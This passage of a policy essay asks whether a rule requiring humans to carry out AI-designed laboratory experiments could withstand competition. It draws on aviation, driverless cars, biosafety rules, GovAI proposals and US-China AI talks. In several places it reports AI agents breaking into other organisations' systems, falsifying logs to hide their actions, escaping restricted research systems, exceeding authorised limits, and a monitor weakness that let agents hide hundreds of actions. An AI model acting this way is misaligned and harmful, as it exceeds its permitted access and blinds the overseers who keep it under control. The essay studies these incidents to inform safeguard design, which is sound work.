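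Anthropic's change to its promise is probably the clearest recent example of competition weakening a burdensome safeguard. The company had written the promise itself, no rival had committed to it, and no outside authority could stop Anthropic from changing it. Anthropic's new position is close to that of the leader in a race model, who can be cautious only while the others are far behind.

In the summer of 2026, companies did pause. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, meaning it could be extremely dangerous in an attacker's hands. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial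 and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

OpenAI acknowledged that these measures brought significant costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored, and staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and the headline suggests that at least one rival was not slowing down. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations after its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several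 weeks.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these flaws before resuming training on 1 October. Reuters reported at the end of September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

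No law required OpenAI to do any of this, and it was in the middle of an intense commercial race, which suggests that competition does not make restraint impossible. Self-interest may be part of the explanation, since a company whose models break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The risk had also become concrete, and it is easier to stop after an accident than to maintain a burdensome safeguard against one that has never happened.

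OpenAI's two training pauses were also short, totaling 25 days. Even if all its research had stopped on those days, a year's work would have taken about 1.07 times as long, roughly the slowdown from human execution in the hypothetical mouse laboratory. In the cell laboratory, human execution doubles the length of every cycle for as long as the rule lasts. OpenAI has shown that it will accept a temporary delay of weeks, but working at half speed indefinitely would be a much larger sacrifice.

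Outsiders learned about the pauses largely from the companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published in October.

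The White House has tried to make such promises more uniform. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Kumari's *US AI accord* describes what it asks of them. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. The agreement does not commit any company to stop training if the checks find problems.

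The accord creates no new legal duties. It fits on a single page, and Trump himself called the approach "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). There is no common auditor or agreed way of testing, so a company could look for a lenient evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her own firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements for evaluators. A company that breaks the accord risks mainly embarrassment, whereas the NIH could take away a scientist's grant.

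A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, and the government could then add firmer measures. The accord is still too recent to count as a safeguard that has survived competition.

### Which safeguards lasted

| Safeguard | Who imposed it | Main cost | Did it bind all rivals? | Could outsiders see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
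| Recombinant DNA pause and rules | Scientists, then the NIH | Seven months, then slower work | Nearly all at first, but later few companies | Often, through publication | Scientists kept the pause, and the NIH loosened the rules as fears faded |
| Second airline pilot | Aviation regulators | Wages | Yes, within each market | Missing pilot yes, false records less easily | Still in force |
| Safety driver | State regulators and companies | Wages | Only within a state | Crashes yes, inattention rarely | Companies removed drivers under permits, and California reversed this for Cruise |
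| AI companies' pledges and pauses | The companies | Training time | No | Mainly if the company disclosed it | Anthropic dropped a pledge, and two companies later paused for weeks |

The evidence is mixed. The safety driver, the flight engineer and Anthropic's abandoned pledge support the expectation that human execution of laboratory work will disappear, but the co-pilot, the scientists of 1974 and the pauses of 2026 give some reason for hope.

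Whether a safeguard adds expense or delay seems to matter more than how large the burden is. Airlines have paid for a second pilot for decades without falling behind competitors. When a safeguard stopped or slowed the work itself, people accepted it for weeks or months and then looked for a way to resume. Competitors in the four cases never accepted a large delay for many years while an important rival was free to ignore the safeguard. Human execution hardly affects speed in mouse research, so there it would be more like the second pilot, while in flow chemistry it would slow the work more and be closer to a training pause.

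The expense of a safeguard can also be enough to end it, as happened with the safety driver. A driver accounts for a large share of the cost of a taxi ride, and California told companies exactly what they had to do to operate without one. Companies that want smaller airline crews face a harder task, because they must show that one pilot is as safe as two before regulators will consider a change. A laboratory safeguard would probably last longer if the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to remove it, but it might also outlast its usefulness. If the NIH had kept its 1976 rules until someone proved every experiment safe, patients might have waited much longer for insulin made by bacteria.

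A safeguard is also more likely to survive if it binds everyone who competes in the same market. An airline can't avoid the two-pilot rule by keeping its methods secret, and a foreign airline flying into Europe must follow much the same rule. Uber, in contrast, escaped California's permit requirement just by moving its cars to a neighbouring state. A laboratory can move more easily than either, because its customers don't care where an experiment takes place.

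Bench scientists have no equivalent of the pilots' unions. Technicians and doctoral students are scattered across thousands of employers, and many of the students hope to leave bench work as soon as they can. If a rule requiring humans to carry out experiments came under pressure, it isn't obvious who would spend years defending it.

These four cases are suggestive at best. They can't establish a rule, and a different selection could have made competition look stronger or weaker. We also tend to remember safeguards that people fought over and forget those that a company quietly dropped. The second pilot has nearly every advantage at once: little effect on speed, a binding rule, a demanding standard of proof and a strong union. We can't tell which of these has kept two people in the cockpit, or whether the technology just isn't good enough yet. Flight engineers also had a union, and they lost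 their jobs once the equipment improved.

Pilots' and drivers' failures are also more visible than those of bench scientists. When an aircraft or a taxi crashes, people know within hours, and investigators can usually find out what went wrong. The most dangerous laboratory experiment may be one that goes as planned. The harm could come months later in another country, and investigators might never trace it to the person or robot that did the work.

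This makes it much harder to judge from experience when people are no longer needed. If a laboratory runs n similar experiments without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the risk per experiment is below about 3/n. The robotic protein project tested 29,527 recipes, so even if those harmless recipes had been a fair test, a clean record would only rule out a risk above roughly one in 10,000. Showing that the risk was below one in a million, which might still be too high for work on dangerous viruses, would take about three million experiments without a disaster, and some way of knowing that none had happened.

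## What the rules require now, and what a lasting rule would need

If regulators can't tell from a clean record when people are no longer needed at the bench, they will have to decide without proof. Existing law gives them little basis for that decision. The main rules for laboratories and for AI require that a person be responsible for an experiment or able to stop a machine, but they don't require anyone to do the physical work.

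### Responsible people in today's rules

American good laboratory practice rules, which cover the safety studies that companies submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), come closest to imposing a personal duty. Each study must have a study director, a scientist or other professional who is responsible for how the study is carried out, interpreted and reported. But the rules expressly allow automated data collection, and a study director can meet every duty without handling a sample. The rules also don't apply to exploratory research, where AI is most likely to be choosing the experiments.

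The NIH Guidelines, which grew out of the 1976 recombinant DNA rules, work through institutional biosafety committees. Each committee has at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. It must review containment, procedures and staff training and approve riskier experiments before they start. For lower-risk experiments, scientists only have to notify the committee when they begin, and many common experiments are exempt. The 2024 edition gives detailed instructions for people at the bench, including a ban on pipetting by mouth, but does not require people to be there.

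The rules for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government considers most dangerous, may give laboratories a slight incentive to use robots. Everyone with access needs federal approval after a background check, so a laboratory that replaces five technicians with a machine has fewer people to clear. It still has to clear anyone who can get hold of the material, which might include whoever programs the machine.

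Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. A 2024 White House framework directed federal funders to require the scientists they fund to buy from suppliers that do this, and an executive order of May 2025 called for a revised version. Screening can stop a dangerous order, but the supplier has no control over who or what handles the DNA after it arrives.

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 doesn't qualify because it has many other uses, but the Act doesn't list running a laboratory as a high-risk use. For the uses it does list, such as hiring, the Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the system. The strictest oversight rule, which covers identifying people remotely from their faces or other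 features, has people check the system's result rather than do any of the work that produced it. It generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### The gap between AI rules and biology rules

AI rules and biology rules partly overlap. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and its accompanying code of practice includes biological weapons among those risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also covers models that give expert-level help with such weapons. Biology rules usually apply to a dangerous experiment whether a person or an AI proposed it.

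The main gap in the rules is at the point where software sends a design to a machine. An AI developer's duties mostly concern what its model might do for a user. A biosafety committee reviews a project that a scientist has described in advance, but an autonomous laboratory may still be selecting new experiments months after the review, each based on the result of the last.

In 2023 NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended stronger biosecurity controls where digital design tools meet physical biology. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposed training and licensing the users of AI science agents, auditing usage logs and supervising the agents' use of tools. It also described how a malicious user could ask an agent for several individually harmless components that become dangerous when combined.

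Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI venture LabOS, is less worried. He told GEN that a rogue AI would still need a human accomplice to make and release a virus, and he pointed to existing protections, including good manufacturing practice, periodic inspections and the FDA's rules on electronic records. Those protections apply mainly to companies making regulated products, and an exploratory laboratory may fall outside all of them. His point about the accomplice is stronger, but it supports keeping people in laboratory work, since robots would remove the need for an accomplice. Cong acknowledges that researchers are making progress in connecting AI to laboratories.

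### GovAI's biosafety agenda

The most relevant recent proposals come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Most discussion of AI and biology is about people who intend harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) argues for more attention to accidents, because AI is likely to increase the speed and volume of biological work. AI may also bring in what GovAI calls grey zone actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the edges of the normal safety system.

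An invented example shows why volume matters. A laboratory that has one accident per 10,000 experiments and runs 2,000 a year can expect an accident every five years. If AI and robots raise the number to 20,000 a year and the accident rate stays the same, it can expect two a year. Human execution would limit the number of experiments. GovAI would rather make each experiment safer, and it gives priority to four measures:

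1. Anyone who wants access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities would first have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
2. A central registry would collect accidents and near misses, including those in AI-enabled work.
3. Insurers, grant-makers and investors would consider biosafety when deciding whom to cover or fund.
4. Self-driving laboratories would get physical containment standards, with stop conditions under which an experiment halts for review.

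The stop conditions are the most relevant to human execution. A laboratory might program its robots to halt if a culture grew ten times faster than predicted. People would then be needed only when the robots halted, so the delay would be small. But somebody has to think of each warning sign beforehand, and an unforeseen danger might not trigger any of them. A technician could notice something that isn't on the list, though nobody knows how often that would happen.

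GovAI suggests that its measures could reduce the incentive to cut corners under competitive pressure. That seems plausible for insurance and funding, because a careless laboratory would pay more or receive less. But none of the four measures would keep people doing laboratory work. A rule that did so would have to cause little delay, bind every serious rival, make violations visible, have powerful defenders, and protect people in ways that less burdensome measures could not.

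### Keeping the delay small

To leave laboratories little reason to cheat, regulators might decide that human execution should never make a research cycle more than 10% longer than with robots. In the invented mouse study, where the robotic cycle takes 96 days, people would have 9.6 extra days and need only six. In ordinary cell work, they would have about 15 extra hours, which would require technicians on call. In fast flow chemistry, they would have less than four extra hours, a limit they probably couldn't meet.

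This allowance shrinks whenever AI or better methods shorten the rest of the cycle. An unchanged rule could therefore barely slow a laboratory in the first year but seriously handicap it by the fifth. Regulators could exempt each field as it sped up, but they would have to keep measuring cycle times, and the exemptions might eventually cover most of biology.

### Binding the rivals that matter

A country can extend a rule to foreign rivals by controlling access to its market. The FDA, for example, expects foreign laboratories to meet its standards when their safety studies support an American application. A drug regulator could likewise refuse data from experiments that robots carried out when the rule required humans to do them.

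Enforcing the rule through market access would work poorly in early research. By the time a company applies to sell a drug, the experiments that gave it a lead may be several years old, so the regulator would need records going back to the beginning. Regulators also can't use market access to control a military laboratory or a company that profits from keeping its discovery secret.

A scientist could claim an AI's design as their own, so a rule based on the organism and the expected result would be easier to enforce than one limited to AI-designed experiments. It would also cover experiments designed entirely by people, but it would affect few laboratories if the list of restricted experiments were short.

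A hobbyist who ignores the rule won't force a drug company to abandon it, because the hobbyist isn't a serious rival, even if they are more likely to have an accident. GovAI's grey zone actors therefore threaten safety more than they threaten the rule's survival.

### How anyone would notice a breach

A liquid-handling robot logs the time and volume of every transfer, and a technician's electronic pipette can do the same. An inspector could also compare a laboratory's output with the size of its staff. In Olsen's protein project, a person set up about 21 reactions an hour, so five people at that pace would set up 4,200 in a 40-hour week. If a laboratory with five technicians produced 20,000 results a week, the inspector would have good reason to ask how. Multichannel pipettes might explain it, but the logs should show that too.

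A capable AI might tamper with the logs. According to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the OpenAI-based agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. The instruments would therefore have to send copies of their logs to a server that neither the AI nor the laboratory could alter. Drug companies already know the technology because the FDA's rules on electronic records require time-stamped audit trails, but those rules cover only records that the FDA requires or receives.

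Suppliers can see what a laboratory buys but not who uses it. A large order of robotic pipette tips reveals very little, because most robotic work would be legal. An order for DNA from a dangerous virus is much more informative, and a supplier could report it to the regulator, who could then inspect the laboratory. But a determined buyer could make the DNA with a benchtop machine or split the order among several companies, a version of the divide-and-conquer approach that Tang and colleagues describe. Suppliers could detect split orders only by sharing information about their customers.

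Inspectors could also check experiments at random. If a laboratory secretly uses robots for a share f of its restricted experiments, and an inspector thoroughly checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is about:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of experiments break the rule, checking 14 at random gives a 51% chance of finding at least one violation. If 0.1% do, it takes 693 checks to get about the same chance. Random checks can therefore catch a company that routinely breaks the rule to gain speed, which may be enough to keep competition fair, but they are unlikely to catch someone who uses a robot for a single catastrophic experiment.

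Staff may notice violations that inspectors miss. A technician who arrives in the morning to find restricted samples already processed could report it, and a regulator could offer a reward for such reports. But as a laboratory automates more of its work, fewer people are there to notice violations.

### Who would defend the rule

Even a sensible rule can lapse if the people who dislike it lobby every year and nobody lobbies for it. Regulators have some reason to defend it, because the public is more likely to blame them for a visible accident than for a medicine that arrived late. But they answer to politicians, who may care more about beating another country.

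GovAI's proposal for insurers seems promising but limited, because an insurer considers only the losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose it insures a laboratory for up to $50 million and believes that human execution lowers the yearly chance of a claim that large from 1% to 0.5%. It would expect to save $250,000 a year and could reduce the premium by that much. If human execution adds $2 million to the wage bill, the discount covers an eighth of the cost. An escaped pathogen could do far more than $50 million of damage, but the insurer wouldn't pay for the rest. Insurers also have little experience of accidents in autonomous laboratories to base prices on.

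Grant-makers have more influence. Public funders can refuse grants to laboratories that break the rule, and they don't need to make a profit. Private investors and AI developers that buy experimental data are less likely to support the rule, since many of them want results quickly. Drug companies would pay extra for human-run experiments only if a regulator refused to accept any other kind.

Laboratory staff would benefit most obviously, since the rule would protect their jobs. Tang and colleagues' idea of licensing users of AI agents could be extended to technicians who carry out restricted experiments. Licensed technicians would form a small profession with a common interest and perhaps a union, and they might defend the rule long after it stopped being useful. For now, though, the trend is away from such a profession. Cong expects a future university laboratory to consist of a principal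 investigator and trainees, with much of the hands-on work automated, which would leave few technicians to defend the rule.

### Cheaper substitutes

A rule will also come under pressure if a less burdensome measure appears to protect people just as well. The following table applies five measures to the invented cell and flow chemistry laboratories, where robotic cycles take 6.08 and 1.58 days. Each figure is the average cycle time under the measure divided by the robotic cycle time without it. The assumptions about waiting and how often experiments need human attention are also invented.

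| Measure | Assumption | Cell work | Flow chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry out everything | Six extra days in every cycle | 1.99 | 4.80 |
| A person approves every plan | Half a day's wait in every cycle | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| A person approves only unlisted actions | Half a day's wait in one cycle out of 20 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Rate limit | At most one cycle every three days | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| People carry out only hazardous work | Six extra days in one cycle out of 20 | 1.05 | 1.19 |

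Approving every plan avoids most of the delay and lets a qualified person see the whole experiment, which a technician handling one step may never do. But the reviewer sees a description of the experiment, not what happens in the dish. Large rounds also make careful review unrealistic. The GPT-5 protein project tested an average of 4,921 recipes per round, and reading each for 30 seconds would take 41 hours. In practice, a reviewer would look at a summary, which the AI might have written.

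Cong's proposal would save more human time. He recommends telling the AI that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Machines could then handle routine work freely. He compares this to a driverless car, whose passenger only chooses the destination.

This arrangement leaves very little delay, as the table shows, but how well it works as a safeguard depends on who writes the protocol. If the AI writes it, the list of permitted actions will already include every action the AI plans to take. A series of permitted actions can also have a dangerous result. Cong himself notes that AIs sometimes exceed their limits, so instructing the AI to follow the list isn't enough. The equipment would have to refuse any command that isn't on the list.

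A rate limit gives people time to examine results, and it keeps the precision of robots without adding wages. It also affects only laboratories that are faster than the limit. The limit would have to cover the number of samples as well as the number of cycles, or a laboratory could run enormous cycles. Unlike a requirement for human laboratory work, a rate limit doesn't make experiments depend on human cooperation. Machines keep working through the permitted experiments whether or not anyone is paying attention, and one of those experiments could be dangerous.

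Requiring human execution only for hazardous experiments would keep a person watching the work where a mistake would do the most harm, with much less delay than requiring it for all lab work. Regulators would have to decide which experiments are hazardous before anyone knows the results, and they would misclassify some.

A more serious objection is that human execution brings people into contact with the most dangerous organisms, and an infected technician can carry a pathogen out of the building. A robot in a sealed chamber can't catch a disease. Nuclear workers have long faced a similar problem with radioactive material, and they often handle it with mechanical arms from behind thick shielding. If a rule counted the use of such arms as human execution when a person controlled each movement, it could keep the technician's judgement and ability to refuse while reducing the risk of infection.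 Using the arms would also be slower than working by hand.

Whether a substitute for human laboratory work is good enough depends on what people want from the safeguard. A rate limit can give people time to reflect, and requiring approval can provide a second opinion, but neither makes the AI depend on people for each physical step. If that dependence is the main goal, nothing fully replaces human hands, though regulators may accept a weaker substitute if the companies they oversee keep complaining about the delay.

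### Whether the United States and China could agree on a rule

A safeguard would not bind all serious rivals if it applied only to American laboratories or only to Chinese ones. The two governments have at least begun to talk about AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), their officials held the first dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced later that month that the dialogue would meet by November. The two presidents also agreed at their summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries.

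Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US treasury secretary Bessent, they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more broadly for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next round of the officials' dialogue, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

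The military understanding is a weak precedent for a laboratory rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments still have to decide which military actions count as major and how much human participation is enough. Having a person approve a strike that machines then carry out would presumably satisfy the understanding, so the closest equivalent in a laboratory is having a person approve plans.

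Bessent said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Requiring human laboratory work would directly affect competition, because it would slow research that both governments want to speed up. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump wants "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, super intelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

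Verification would be hard even if both leaders wanted a deal. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. Inspectors could at least recognise an illegal weapons programme if they found one. A breach of a human-execution rule would be harder to recognise, because the same laboratory with the same organisms might be legal or illegal depending on whether a person or a robot had done the work that day.

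The dialogue could more realistically handle accident reports. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. GovAI's proposed registry of AI-related biological accidents could supply the American half of this system. If the system worked for a few years, the two sides might agree on a short list of experiments that neither would leave to robots. A general rule for all AI-designed research seems far beyond what the dialogue could achieve.

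### A tiered rule, worked through

Suppose a country adopted the following rule, which combines several of the measures above:

| Tier | Example | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Growing harmless yeast or testing a catalyst | Keep the robots' logs |
| Supervised | Studying bacteria that cause treatable illness | Approve the protocol and any action not listed in it |
| Restricted | Making a live, dangerous virus, or an experiment likely to help a pathogen spread | Carry out every physical step once a dangerous organism could be present |

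The tiers depend on the organism and the expected result, as the NIH's precautions largely do, so an experiment falls into the same tier whether a person or an AI designed it.

Most laboratories would face little delay, because robots would run freely in the open tier. The restricted tier would slow a few specialists much more. In the microbiology example with half a day of growing time, a week of human bench work made the cycle 3.3 times as long as with robots. If trained technicians were ready and finished the work in two days, the cycle would be only 1.4 times as long. The real figures could be higher, since people might need extra time for protective clothing and decontamination that robots wouldn't. A government could pay for the technicians, since they would be protecting everyone else.

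The rule would be easier to extend to rivals than a general one, because there are only a few dozen maximum-containment laboratories in the world and governments own or fund many of them. However, much dangerous work takes place one containment level down, where there are far more laboratories. The rule would be hardest to keep during an epidemic, when companies racing to develop a vaccine might need restricted experiments and every day of delay could mean more deaths. It would probably need an emergency waiver, which a health ministry could grant for a named project and a fixed number of weeks. But the ministry might have trouble withdrawing the waiver once laboratories had bought the robots and found that they worked.

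To make violations visible, a laboratory could keep restricted samples in a freezer that opens only when two authorised people are present, so a robot couldn't start without them. Cameras and tamper-proof logs would record who did the rest of the work, and DNA suppliers would report undeclared work to the regulator. A secret laboratory that made its own DNA would evade all of these checks, as it would most other rules.

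The regulator, the licensed technicians and people who live near the laboratories would have reason to defend the restricted tier. Opposition would be weaker than to a general ban on robotic execution. Ginkgo, for example, could still sell its machines for nearly all the uses it advertises. But it would still want to keep the restricted tier small, and it could more easily argue for moving one type of experiment at a time into the supervised tier.

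A regulator could partly test by experiment whether a less burdensome safeguard could replace the restricted tier. It could write harmless protocols that look like fragments of forbidden work and mix them with ordinary ones. Some would go to technicians as bench instructions and others to reviewers as plans for a robot. If technicians questioned eight out of ten of the test protocols and reviewers only three, the restricted tier would be catching suspicious work that approval misses. If the results were reversed, the main remaining argument for requiring human technicians would be that the AI couldn't continue without them.
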